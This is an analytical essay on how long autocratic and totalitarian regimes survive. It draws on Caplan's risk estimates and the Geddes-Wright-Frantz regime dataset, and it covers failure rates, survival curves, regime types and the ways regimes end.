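# How long autocratic regimes last, and what that says about totalitarian rule with advanced AI

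## What counts as a regime, and why its lifespan matters

An autocracy is a country whose rulers took power without a reasonably fair and competitive election, or won one and then changed the rules to limit competition in the next. Most states in recorded history have been autocracies. Political scientists keep lists of the modern ones that record when each began and ended and how it fell. They use these lists to study why some last a year or two and others most of a century. Totalitarian regimes are the most extreme kind of autocracy. They try to subordinate all of social life to the state and an official ideology. Only a few arose in the twentieth century, the largest being Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao.

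In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted less than thirteen years. The chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection on dangers to humanity as a whole, and the answer determines whether totalitarianism belongs in it. If something in totalitarian rule causes it to end early, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If these regimes ended early by chance, a later one could learn from them and last indefinitely.

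Caplan leans towards luck as the explanation. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only crushing military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were very secure while their policies starved millions. In his view, the weak point was succession. New leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries for comparison, which is why Caplan fears that case most.

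He put a number on it. The chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more is, he guessed, 5%. The guess moves a great deal with the assumptions:

- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents stay free to use it as they like, but 10% if governments regulate it extensively;
- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, but 25% if it falls to one.

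The last pair matters most. Caplan's estimates of 25% if the world becomes a single country and 5% overall imply that he thinks the chance of it becoming one is at most one in five. In an Econlib post the same year, he wrote that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking it too seriously.

*David Althaus's Shortform* reports that Stephen Clare put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Caplan's guess is 1,500 times as high, though the two don't measure quite the same thing, because "indefinitely" is a stricter condition than Caplan's "a thousand years". Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that such a regime will control some non-trivial part of humanity's future.

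### Base rates and reference classes

Caplan's 5% combines the chance that a world totalitarian government arises with the chance that it then lasts. The records of past regimes bear mostly on the second. They can supply a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. If 30 of 100 past regimes lasted at least 25 years, the base rate for lasting that long is 30%. This is a starting point for predicting what the next regime will do, though it doesn't settle the question, and anyone who expects a very different figure needs a reason to think that regime is different.

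The main difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to compare against. Totalitarian regimes alone provide only a handful of observations, and fewer than there seem to be, because the communist governments of the Soviet bloc fell together; Caplan treats their collapse as basically one data point. Counting every autocracy since the Second World War gives hundreds of cases, but they include juntas that governed for two years and had almost nothing in common with Stalin's state. No statistical rule determines how wide the class should be, and no class includes a world government without foreign rivals, since there has never been one. A base rate therefore has to be accompanied by an account of why past regimes ended and whether the same causes would still be at work.

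### Leaders, regimes and spells

Measuring how long autocracies last requires first deciding whose lifespan to count. When a dictator falls, one of three things happens. The same group may keep governing, as in Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak, from President Anwar Sadat's inner circle, took over after Islamic extremists assassinated Sadat. The country may move towards democracy, as Tunisia did after the dictator Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011. Or a quite different autocracy may replace the old one, as in Iran after the Shah fell in 1979. *New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, opens with these examples because earlier datasets tended not to distinguish the three outcomes clearly.

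Their own dataset covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. Informal rules count because many autocracies hide the real rules behind a democratic constitution. They code a regime as ended when someone outside it wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes it and a government with different rules follows, or when the ruling group itself changes the rules so much that a different set of people can lead or make policy.

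A regime can therefore outlive any one leader, and an autocratic spell (an unbroken run of years without democracy) can contain several regimes. Iran has had a single spell since 1925, with two regimes and five rulers.

| Ruler | In office | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Reza Shah Pahlavi | 1925–1941 | Monarchy, 1925–1979 |
| Mohammad Reza Shah Pahlavi | 1941–1979 | Monarchy, 1925–1979 |
| Ruhollah Khomeini | 1979–1989 | Islamic Republic, since 1979 |
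| Ali Khamenei | 1989–2026 | Islamic Republic, since 1979 |
| Mojtaba Khamenei | since 2026 | Islamic Republic, since 1979 |

Even this clear case takes some judgement. Some observers regard the government of Mohammad Mossadegh in the early 1950s as democratic, which would split the autocratic spell in two. Geddes and colleagues disagree, arguing that the Shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system at will.

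The newest row of the table shows that a regime can outlast its leader. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported that American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 and that his son had the post a week later. President Trump had said that the war would pave the way for Iranians to rise up. By June the Islamic Republic had survived the war intact, according to the experts and rights groups in Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026). Stephen N R (2026), in *Unseen for nine months*, wrote that in early December the new leader had still not appeared in public, that there was no new photograph or recording of him, and that the security establishment's influence appeared to have grown. If security officers came to choose the leaders and set policy in place of the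 clergy, that change would mark the start of a new regime under the Geddes rules, even if the country kept its name and constitution.

### Which lifespan matters to someone who fears permanent oppression

Leader tenure seems the least important of the three. In the decades after 1945, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, so waiting for a leader to go is an unreliable way to end one. The exception is a regime that depends on one person, which is why Caplan worries about life extension. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

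The harder choice is whether to measure the regime or the spell, meaning an unbroken period of autocracy that can include several regimes. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues counted led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes ended in democracy. In Iran in 1979, for example, the regime fell, but people did not get to choose the next government in a free election. If the fear is that people will never again be free, the spell is the better measure, because regime durations will make the prospect look better than it is.

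But a single spell can include very different autocracies. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in about three years, and the end of that regime greatly benefited the survivors, whatever came after it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* connects Caplan's worry with what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an enforced unrecoverable dystopia, in which a few people hold the rest in a terrible condition with no way out. The length of a spell is too broad a measure of that danger because it includes years under mild dictatorships, and the length of a regime is too narrow because one murderous government can succeed another. A better measure would be how long totalitarian rule lasts without a break, under however many regimes, but nobody can estimate that well from so few cases.

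Regime duration is still the best place to start. A country cannot leave autocracy until the regime in power ends, so autocratic rule lasts at least as long as that regime. A regime's breakdown also makes a different political future possible, though the outcome is often bad.

### Kinds of autocracy

Regimes differ in who can restrain the leader. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. In Mexico, for example, the party's rule went on as before when a general, Manuel Ávila Camacho, handed the presidency to a civilian lawyer, Miguel Alemán. In a military regime, the officer corps as an institution holds this control, and other officers can check the leader. Bolivia had such a regime from 1969 to 1971, under a junta of senior commanders.

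A personalist regime is one in which neither party nor army can restrain the ruler, though the ruler may well be a military officer. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but he shut most of the military out of decisions, so Geddes and colleagues class his government as personalist, while another well-known dataset classes it as military. Geddes and colleagues also use further categories, including monarchy, as well as hybrids. These categories divide a continuum, and some regimes fall close to a boundary. Egypt and Tunisia before 2011 were both near the line between dominant-party and personalist rule, and a slightly different reading would have changed their classification.

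The dataset has no "totalitarian" category. The usual checklist for totalitarianism comes from the historian Richard Pipes, whom Caplan quotes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Stalin's Soviet Union had all of these. The checklist describes what a government does to its people, whereas the dataset sorts regimes by who holds power, so the two can give different dates for the same country. Caplan dates the end of Chinese totalitarianism to soon after Mao died in 1976, when Deng Xiaoping let people resume relatively normal lives, but the Communist Party's regime is still in power. A good deal of confusion about how long "such regimes" last comes from switching between the length of the totalitarian period and the length of the regime.

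### Failure rates and survival curves

The annual failure rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year ends during it. If 100 regimes begin together and face a constant rate of 5%, about five fall in the first year. In the second year the 5% applies to the 95 that remain, so the number that fall each year shrinks even though the risk to each survivor stays the same. The survival curve shows the share of regimes still in power at each age, and the median lifespan is the age at which that share drops to one half.

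If the rate is constant, the curve has a simple formula:

S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here S(t) is the share of regimes still in power after t years and h is the annual rate. The median comes from setting S(t) to one half, which gives t = ln 2 / h, or roughly 0.69 divided by h. At 5% a year that is 0.69 / 0.05, or about 14 years. About 61% of the regimes reach their tenth year, 8% their fiftieth, and fewer than 1% their hundredth. The mean lifespan is 1/h, or 20 years, longer than the median because a few survivors pull it up. (Strictly, a 5% chance each year gives 0.95 multiplied by itself t times. The exponential treats the risk as continuous, and at rates this low the difference is small.)

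A constant rate means that a regime that has lasted fifty years is as likely to fall in the next year as one that has lasted five. But the rate may well change as regimes age, which statisticians call duration dependence. If it does, the formula will be inaccurate, especially over long periods.

The rate is also hard to estimate because some regimes have not ended yet. The data from Geddes and colleagues stop in 2010, when 54 dictatorships were still in power, including Iran's Islamic Republic, then 31 years old. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning we know only that each regime's full lifespan is at least as long as the years on record.

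Regimes still in power when the data end, called censored regimes, are easy to mishandle. If one regime fell after 5 years, another fell after 15, and a third is still in power after 40, leaving out the survivor gives two failures in 20 regime-years, or 10% a year. Treating the survivor as if it fell on the last day of the data gives three failures in 60 regime-years, or 5%. The correct method is to include its 40 years but no failure, which gives two failures in 60, or about 3.3%. Under the constant-rate formula, the implied median lifespans are about 7, 14 and 21 years, respectively. Long-lived regimes are the most likely to be censored, and they are also the most important to get right for anyone worried about permanent rule.

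An autocratic spell continues when one autocracy replaces another, so it can last longer than a single regime. If regimes fail at 5% a year, half of the failures lead to another autocracy, and the new regimes fail at the same rate, then spells end at 2.5% a year. By the same arithmetic, the median spell lasts 28 years, compared with 14 for a single regime.

Caplan's question can now be restated in terms of h. If totalitarian rule itself kept h high, a future totalitarian regime would have the same h. If h was high because of enemy armies, richer neighbours and ageing rulers, a regime without those problems would have a lower h and a proportionally longer median lifespan, about 139 years at 0.5% a year. Anyone who argues that advanced AI would make such a regime permanent has to hold that AI would bring h close to zero and that h would stay there.

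## How long each type of autocracy has lasted since 1946

In Geddes and colleagues' dataset, the median autocratic regime of the postwar decades lasted 14 years. They found that about 13% of military regimes ended in any given year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. A forecast for a future regime therefore depends heavily on which type it resembles, and also on why the types differ. If long-lived ruling parties survived because they began in favourable conditions, a dictator who copies their organisation may gain very little.

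### Dating a regime

Geddes and colleagues classified each country in each year from 1946 to 2010 as autocratic, democratic, not yet independent, under foreign occupation, under a provisional government preparing for democracy, or without a central government. The autocratic category covers 4,587 country-years and 280 regimes. If years without a central government counted as autocratic, Somalia after its government fell in 1991 would be wrongly recorded as a long-lasting dictatorship.

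Geddes, Wright and Frantz tied the start and end of each regime to a particular event, usually an obvious one such as a coup or a lost election. In less obvious cases, the choice of event can change a regime's length by decades. They count an election as ending a dictatorship only if the incumbent's side loses and leaves office. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), they call this rule conservative because they treat a regime as continuing unless they are sure it has ended. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings seized power in 1981, and many analysts date the return of democracy to the first multiparty election in 1992. Geddes and colleagues date it to 2000, when the incumbent side first lost, so they count the regime as lasting 19 years instead of 11.

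Other rules shorten the recorded lifespans of regimes. A coup that replaces one general with another from the same command council counts only as a change of leader. But if the new officers draw their support from different ethnic groups, as Thomas Sankara's faction did when it replaced Saye Zerbo's in Burkina Faso, the coup starts a new regime. A peaceful handover can also start one. In Cameroon, Ahmadou Ahidjo, a northern Muslim with a coalition from several regions, passed the presidency to his prime minister, Paul Biya, who soon concentrated power in his own small southern ethnic group. Geddes and colleagues therefore date a new regime from 1983. If both presidencies were counted as one regime, it would have lasted fifty years by 2010.

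When an elected government gradually turns authoritarian, there may be no clear event that marks the start of the autocracy. In an earlier draft of their 2014 article, Geddes and colleagues said they looked for the first arrest of opposition leaders or the exclusion of opposition deputies from the legislature. They date Venezuela's current autocracy to 2005, after about three years in which Hugo Chávez's elected government harassed its opponents, arrested some of their leaders and interfered with the media.

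The project began with a smaller study, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999), which compared 163 regimes in 94 countries. Geddes left out monarchies, autocracies that lasted less than three years, and states that gained independence in 1990 or later. The 2014 dataset includes all of these for countries that meet its population limit. The 2018 book built on the same records and added data on characteristics that can change from year to year while a regime is in power. The project's page, *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, lists a measure of personalism among the book's data.

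The official Geddes series still stops on the last day of 2010. The Quality of Government Institute's catalogue entry, *Autocratic Regime Data*, lists June 2014 as the date of the last update. Xavier Marquez's *Selection from the Geddes, Wright, and Frantz Autocratic Regimes dataset* uses the case descriptions to fill in years before 1945. The *Political Regimes of the World Dataset* has similar categories and runs from 1800 to 2019, but its compilers apply their own rules, so its last nine years can't simply be added to the Geddes series.

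The data stop at the end of 2010. Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia two weeks later, in January 2011, and the regimes in Egypt, Libya and Yemen then fell too. All four, which began between 1952 and 1978, are therefore censored cases, meaning that the data don't include their end dates. Together they make up about 7% of the regimes in power at the cutoff.

### A rate of 4.9% a year

By that date 57 of the 280 regimes were still in power, according to *all_gwf_periods*, the documentation for a public copy of the data. The other 223 had ended. (A footnote in the 2014 article gives 54 survivors, which would mean 226 endings and barely changes the result.) Dividing the endings by the years of exposure gives the annual failure rate:

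h = 223 / 4,587 = 0.0486, or about 4.9% a year

The constant-rate formula then gives a median lifespan of 0.693 / 0.0486, or 14.3 years. The median that Geddes and colleagues report is 14.

The divisor correctly counts only the years since 1946, even for older regimes. Mexico's regime began in 1915, so the count leaves out its first 31 years. Other regimes that began around then collapsed before 1946 and are not in the data. Counting Mexico's early years but not those failures would make autocracy look more durable than it was.

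If the endings were independent of one another, chance alone would give the 4.9% rate an uncertainty range of about 4.2% to 5.5%. The real range is wider because regimes often fall in waves, so the endings weren't fully independent.

Regimes may face very different risks despite the close match between 14.3 and 14. Suppose 100 regimes start together, and half of them fail at 13% a year and half at 2%. In the first year, about seven fail. After twenty years, only about 4 of the higher-risk regimes and 34 of the lower-risk ones remain, so the combined failure rate has dropped to about 3% even though no single regime has become safer. An average like 4.9% therefore tends to be too high for a regime that has already lasted decades and too low for a new junta.

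### Leaders, regimes and spells compared

On average, autocratic regimes last longer than individual autocrats. Geddes and colleagues compared their regime records with Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, and found that the average time before a leader's ouster was about seven years, half the figure for regimes. The gap varies by regime type. About 5% of monarchs lost their thrones each year, while about 2% of monarchies ended. In military regimes, between 16% and 20% of leaders fell each year, depending on the source, compared with 13% of regimes. Personal dictators and their regimes fell at similar rates, as one would expect when a regime depends so heavily on one person. The figures for leaders exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions, so actual turnover was higher.

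Autocratic spells last longer than regimes. They are usually measured with Polity, a dataset that scores every country from −10 to 10 on things like electoral competition and limits on the executive. If a spell lasts until a country's score reaches 7, the median spell is 28 years, exactly twice the median for regimes. The earlier arithmetic for spells gave the same figure, but the exact match is partly luck, because Polity scores don't track which group governs. When Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, a different group took power, but the country's scores barely changed because neither man faced much restraint.

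Polity also has a variable called Durable, which restarts its count of years whenever a country's score moves by three points in a year. By that measure, the average duration falls to about eight years. A researcher relying on it would also get some odd results, such as recording the Islamic Revolution as a step into democracy because Iran's score rose by several points in 1979.

The political scientists José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland built the other main rival dataset. Their classification of countries as democracies or dictatorships gives a median spell of 23 years. They also sort dictators into civilians, monarchs and military men, where "military" means anyone who has ever worn a uniform. This rule is simple and easy to repeat, and it gives them more than twice as many years of military rule as Geddes and colleagues find. But it is a poor guide to when one regime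 replaces another. Current or former military men governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, for example. General Barrientos ran a populist alliance with civilians until 1969, a junta of commanders held power until 1971, and Colonel Banzer then set up a personal dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues count these as three regimes, while going by uniforms would give only one.

Mixing up these measures has led researchers to wrong conclusions. In a highly respected book on democracy and development, Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. But they had used spells, so their results would not have shown a crisis that brought down one dictator and installed another. As Geddes and colleagues point out, Przeworski's team had found only that crises don't make democracy more likely.

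The choice of measure matters most for military and personalist rule. Regimes of those two types together had a median life of eight years, against 23 for the Cheibub spells, so a typical spell contained several of them in succession. A junta is likely to fall fairly soon, but the country may still have decades of autocracy ahead. For dominant-party regimes and monarchies, the two measures give similar results, apart from some very long spells. An established ruling party usually stays in power for about the whole spell.

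### Failure rates by type

Of the 280 regimes, 100 were personalist, 51 dominant-party, 49 military and 19 monarchies. Another 23 mixed military and personalist rule. The remaining 38 include party hybrids, oligarchies such as South Africa before 1994, and countries where the army controlled an elected government from behind the scenes. When Geddes and colleagues calculate rates by type, they count the military-personalist hybrids and the regimes the army controlled from behind the scenes as military, and the party hybrids and oligarchies as dominant-party.

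At a collapse rate of 13% a year, half of a group of military regimes would be gone in little more than five years. At 2% a year, losing half of a group of monarchies would take about 35 years. The monarchy rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 collapses and seven survivors, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 1% and 3.5%.

For ruling parties and personal dictators taken separately, Geddes's 1999 study is useful. She gave the number of regimes of each type that had ended by 1998, the number still in power, and the average age of both groups. With the survivors treated as censored cases, these give annual failure rates and medians. (She wrote "single-party" for what the later work calls dominant-party.)

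| Type | Ended by 1998 (average life) | Still in power (average age) | Annual failure rate | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 31 (8.8 years) | 4 (7.3 years) | 10% | 7 years |
| Personalist | 43 (15.1 years) | 8 (18.8 years) | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Dominant-party with personalist features | 8 (15.0 years) | 3 (39.0 years) | 3.4% | 21 years |
| Dominant-party | 17 (22.7 years) | 17 (35.1 years) | 1.7% | 40 years |

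Among regimes that had ended by 1998, dominant-party regimes lasted about two and a half times as long as juntas. The ratio is nearly six when surviving regimes are included, because half of the dominant-party regimes were still in power that year.

Geddes also calculated that in an average five-year period between 1945 and 1994, 35% of military regimes, 20% of personalist regimes and 8% of dominant-party regimes fell. Those rates are equivalent to about 8%, 4.4% and 1.7% a year. The first two are slightly lower than in the table, probably because a regime that took power late in a five-year period had less time to fall within it.

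Geddes's rate of 10% for military regimes is lower than the later figure of 13%, probably mainly because she excluded autocracies that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. An earlier study by Eric Nordlinger included such cases and found that military regimes lasted five years on average, compared with nine in Geddes's study.

The dominant-party figure depends even more on the counting rules. Geddes counted a ruling party's regime as over only after the party had lost an election and left office. By 1998, six of these parties, including Mexico's and Tanzania's, had won elections that outside observers judged free and fair. Under a looser rule that treats such countries as democratic, her counts become 22 endings and 11 survivors. The annual rate of endings rises to 2.4%, and the implied median drops from 40 years to 29. She also measured each regime's age from its founding,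 even if that was before 1946, which makes all of these rates somewhat too low. She left out regimes that foreign armies kept in power.

Failure rates also varied by period. On average, about 6% of dominant-party regimes fell in each five-year period before 1990, compared with 26% between 1990 and 1994. A forecast made in 1989 from the previous 45 years of data would have greatly underestimated how many would fall in the next five years.

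Even so, the differences between types are too large for disagreements over coding to explain. At these rates, a new junta has a less than 1% chance of reaching its fiftieth year, a personal dictatorship about 7%, and a dominant-party regime about 42%, or 31% under the looser rule.

### Why juntas leave and parties stay

Geddes attributed the gap to differences in what people inside each kind of regime want. Drawing on decades of research on soldiers, she argued that most professional officers value the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces above all else. For them, the worst outcome is one part of the army fighting another. So when some officers are considering a coup, the rest care less about whether it is a good idea than about which side everyone else will take.

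She modeled this as a game between two factions, a majority that prefers to stay in the barracks and a minority that prefers to govern. Each cell lists the majority's payoff first.

| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority intervenes** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the argument depends on their order. A minority that attempts a coup alone faces court martial or execution (−20). A majority that takes power against resistance gets a damaged army and a weak hold on government (0). The two stable outcomes are everybody in government and everybody in the barracks, because in either case a faction that moves alone does worse.

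Spain's failed coup of 1981 shows how much officers' expectations of one another matter in a coup. A small group seized the parliament, expecting the rest of the officer corps to go along, and most of it probably would have. But King Juan Carlos immediately telephoned the senior commanders to tell them he would resist, which one plotter later said they should prevent next time by cutting his phone line. Some commanders obeyed him out of loyalty, while others took the call as a sign of which side their colleagues would choose and wanted to be on it.

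The same reasoning applies when the army is already in power. Quarrels over policy or the succession arise in every dictatorship, but in a military one they threaten to split the army. Officers can remove that threat by giving up power and returning to the barracks. The loss is bearable because most of them keep their rank and careers, and nervous new governments often raise their pay.

Unlike military officers, party officials have no military career to return to if they leave office. In Geddes's second game, a rival faction and the leader's faction each end up in or out of office. The rival faction's payoff is listed first.

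| | Leader's faction in office | Leader's faction out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival faction in office** | 8, 10 | 5, 1 |
| **Rival faction out** | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

Both party factions do best when both hold office. A leader who shuts rivals out gets a payoff of 9 instead of 10, so established parties tend to buy off their critics. Geddes called this a stag hunt, after hunters who must all keep their places in a circle to trap the animal. In a true stag hunt, though, a player who expects the others to leave does better to leave too. With Geddes's payoffs, holding office is each faction's best choice whatever the other does. The army's game, unlike the party's, has a stable outcome outside government. Geddes uses this difference to explain why a leadership struggle can end a junta, while ordinary party officials stay out of leadership struggles in their party and wait to see who wins.

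Personal dictatorships resemble parties in this respect, but the stakes are harsher, because a faction that loses the ruler's favour may face poverty, exile, prison or assassination. Those who stay in favour usually depend on him for their income, so they have little choice but to stick with him. However, these regimes lack a way of replacing him. Of the 51 personalist regimes in the 1999 study, only four survived for more than a short time after the dictator died or lost power: Salazar's in Portugal, Somoza's in Nicaragua, Tubman's in Liberia and Duvalier's in Haiti. In three of the four, a son or son-in-law took over. Geddes argues that so few survive because such rulers get rid of able and ambitious followers, whom they see as dangerous.

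Income changes before regimes fell give the theory some support. In the year before a regime ended, income per person grew by an average of 0.4% under military regimes, fell by 0.5% under personalist regimes, and fell by about 4% under dominant-party regimes. So officers left power during mild economic trouble, while parties held on through serious slumps. The party average comes from fewer than twenty regimes, though, so a few disasters could account for much of it.

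Fear of what follows a loss of power may help explain why personal dictators hold on, but it seems less able to explain why dominant-party regimes last longest. According to Geddes and colleagues, when democracy followed, 80% of dominant-party leaders escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 63% of military rulers and only 36% of personal dictators. The loss of office itself seems to be what deters party officials from giving up power.

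A ruling party may also help a dictator keep his allies loyal. He can promise them a share of power, but they have reason to doubt him because he could break the promise once he feels secure. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a party can make the promise believable, provided that it really controls who gets political posts and that everyone expects it to last. Allies who trust the arrangement have less reason to plot. The party therefore keeps the regime alive partly because people expect the party to survive. Such a regime could last for decades and then collapse quickly once expectations changed, which would fit the jump in party failures after 1990.

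### Does the type of regime cause its long life?

Party regimes may last longer partly because the groups able to build strong parties would have lasted anyway. A movement that fought a long war, or organised supporters in every district before it took office, starts with advantages that a small group of officers does not have. Geddes and colleagues give this explanation some support in *How Dictatorships Work*, where they argue that the traits of the group that seizes power, which are observable before the dictatorship begins, shape how it governs afterwards. If so, the 40-year median for party regimes partly reflects the kind of group that founds them, and a general who sets up a party after his coup shouldn't expect his regime to last as long. Poverty may also partly explain why military and personalist regimes are shorter-lived. Many of their breakdowns happened in poor countries, which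 are more prone to new authoritarian takeovers whoever governs them.

The political scientist Anne Meng doubts that ruling parties are generally strong. In her view, many are weak organisations that cannot restrain the leader and do not outlive the founder. Geddes's definitions exclude some of these parties, because the 1999 study counted a party as dominant only if it exercised some power over the leader at least part of the time. Juan Perón founded a party in Argentina but kept nearly all the decisions for himself, so Geddes classed his regime as personalist. Excluding such weak parties makes it less surprising that the remaining ones look durable. Borderline cases like Mubarak's Egypt also show that the classification is imperfect. If Meng is right, the dominant-party average understates how long a really strong party lasts and overstates what a dictator gains by founding one.

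Another problem is that each regime gets a single label even if its character changes over time. Personal dictatorships usually begin with a group seizing power together, and one member later comes to dominate the rest. In Chile in 1973, the other commanders accepted Augusto Pinochet as head of their junta partly because he seemed a dull man who respected rules. In 1999, Geddes classified regimes that changed in this way by their later, usually more stable period. But a junta that falls in its second year has had little time to change, so it still counts as a military regime.

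That alone can create a gap. Suppose every junta faces the same 10% annual risk of losing power, and half of those still in power after five years turn into personal dictatorships, with no effect on the risk. Those that turned personalist would last 15 years on average and the others about 8. Geddes's averages for finished regimes were 15.1 and 8.8 years. The similarity depends on the numbers chosen for the example and doesn't prove that personal rule had no effect, but it does mean that the averages cannot show that personal rule made regimes last longer.

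The newer data avoid much of this problem because they track how personalized a regime is from year to year. "Why Dictatorships Fall", a chapter in Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), finds that regimes led by soldiers still don't last as long as civilian ones, and that personalization makes military-led regimes more durable and party-led regimes less so. Causation could run partly the other way in military-led regimes, since a leader who is already secure can more easily push his colleagues aside. That objection is much weaker for party-led regimes, because if secure leaders were the ones who personalized, personalized regimes should last longer, but they are shorter-lived.

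The result for parties is directly relevant to totalitarian rule because Stalin and Mao each governed through a party they personally dominated. In the 1999 figures, dominant-party regimes with personalist features failed at 3.4% a year, twice the rate of other dominant-party regimes. But only eight of the regimes with personalist features had ended. With so few cases, their median lifespan could be anywhere from about 10 years to almost 50, even if chance is the only source of error.

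## How autocratic regimes end

An annual failure rate combines coups, lost elections and foreign invasions. Anyone applying that rate to a future regime needs to separate them, because a regime with a perfectly loyal army would escape coups but could still lose a war. Geddes and colleagues recorded the event that ended each of the 223 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010.

| How the regime ended | Number | Share of endings | Rate per year in power |
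|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 35% | 1.7% |
| Election | 59 | 26% | 1.3% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Rule change by insiders | about 18 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Insurgents | 17 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Foreign invasion or imposition | about 9 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Dissolution of the state | about 5 | 2% | 0.1% |

The exact counts come from *all_gwf_periods* and account for all but 32 endings. The three approximate counts come from rounded percentages in Geddes and colleagues' 2018 book and could be off by one. Dissolution includes states that broke up or joined another state, and dictatorships that collapsed without any government taking control of most of the country.

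Some insiders who changed the rules gave up their monopoly on power, for instance by extending the vote to people whom an oligarchy had excluded, while others kept the country autocratic. The codebook in *gwf_all* has a separate code for a new autocratic leader who changes the rules and stays in power, which fits Cameroon's handover from Ahidjo to Biya. The book appears to merge the two kinds of rule change.

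Statisticians call these competing causes. Each has its own annual rate, only one can happen first, and the rates add up to the overall 4.9%. A regime that fell to a coup in its tenth year could not lose an election in its twelfth, so a cause that accounts for a small share of endings may still be dangerous to a regime that avoids the others.

In most of the endings, 125 of 223, nobody died in the events that brought the regime down. More than a thousand people died in each of 28 others. Coups, uprisings and insurgents ended 132 regimes, but only 98 endings of any kind involved deaths, so at least 34 of these 132 regimes were forced out without anyone being killed.

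### The last event and the reasons behind it

The event recorded as ending a regime may not be the reason it ended, and elections are the clearest example. Of the 59 regimes that ended with an election, 28 ended when the incumbent lost and 31 when an opponent won with no incumbent running. In some of these elections, the ruling party had expected to win. In others, most of them organised by military governments, the rulers had already agreed to leave and the vote only decided who would succeed them. In Argentina, defeat in the Falklands war in 1982 and protests against military rule did more to end the regime than the election of 1983 did. After the defeat and the protests, the junta replaced General Galtieri with General Bignone, who oversaw the election.

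Egypt could go under either heading. Mass demonstrations forced Hosni Mubarak to resign in 2011, but the officers who had supported the regime since 1952 stayed in charge until their candidate lost the 2012 election. The 2018 book dates the regime's end to 2012, but a later list by two of its authors dates it to 2011.

### Why coups are the commonest ending

A handful of officers can carry out a coup in a day or two, because lower ranks usually obey orders. An uprising needs crowds willing to risk being shot, sometimes for months, and an insurgency has to arm and feed its fighters, sometimes for years. An election defeat takes the most people, usually close to half of the country's adults, though each of them only has to vote.

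Coups are also risky, and about half fail. Geddes and colleagues argue that ambitious rivals choose a safer route to power, such as elections, when they have one. Dictatorships without multiparty elections had 14 coup attempts per hundred years in power, compared with 9.6 for those with them. Elections may not explain the whole difference, since a ruler who already feels safe from his army is more likely to risk holding them.

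Whatever the method, people who once served the regime often lead the effort against it, because they have the money and contacts. The book sets out an insider's choice as a comparison of expected payoffs. In a simplified form, he deserts when

pB + (1 − p)L < (1 − p)N − pC

Here p is the chance he gives the regime of surviving, and B is what he gets by staying loyal if it does. L is what a loyalist keeps if the regime falls, N is what a deserter can expect from the next one, and C is the punishment for deserting a regime that survives. Solving for p gives

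p < (N − L) / (N − L + B + C)

Suppose B is 10, L is 2, N is 8 and C is 10. The threshold is then 6/26, so he stays loyal until he thinks the regime has less than a 23% chance of surviving. Doubling the punishment, C, lowers the threshold to 17%. If the ruler instead takes away his post and B drops to zero, the threshold rises to 38%.

Demoting an ally can be dangerous for an autocrat. Abd al-Karim Qassem, who came to power in Iraq's 1958 coup, pushed his closest collaborator, Abd al-Salam Aref, out of the inner circle by naming him ambassador to Germany. Aref came back to challenge him, went to prison, and a few years later led the coup that overthrew Qassem.

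Each insider's p is a guess about what everyone else will do. One defection, or one demonstration that the police fail to disperse, lowers it for all the other insiders. Those with the highest thresholds then desert, which lowers p again and may lead the next group to desert too. A regime can therefore look stable until shortly before it collapses, so outward calm is weak evidence that it will last, particularly where people have good reason to hide their opinions.

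### Who leaves and who has to be forced out

Force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party ones. Geddes and colleagues count coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions as force, and elections and rule changes by insiders as unforced endings. Military regimes, by contrast, ended more often without force than with it.

What rulers expect to happen to them after losing power probably explains much of the difference. When another autocracy followed, only 16% of personal dictators escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 36% of dominant-party leaders and 37% of military rulers. When democracy followed, a party leader's chances were 44 percentage points higher, but a personal dictator's were only 20 points higher. A personal dictator therefore has less to gain from a negotiated exit, and he usually lacks a strong party or army that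 could later hold the new government to its promises. The comparison may exaggerate how much democracy itself protects former rulers, because those who leave peacefully have usually given fewer people reason to want revenge.

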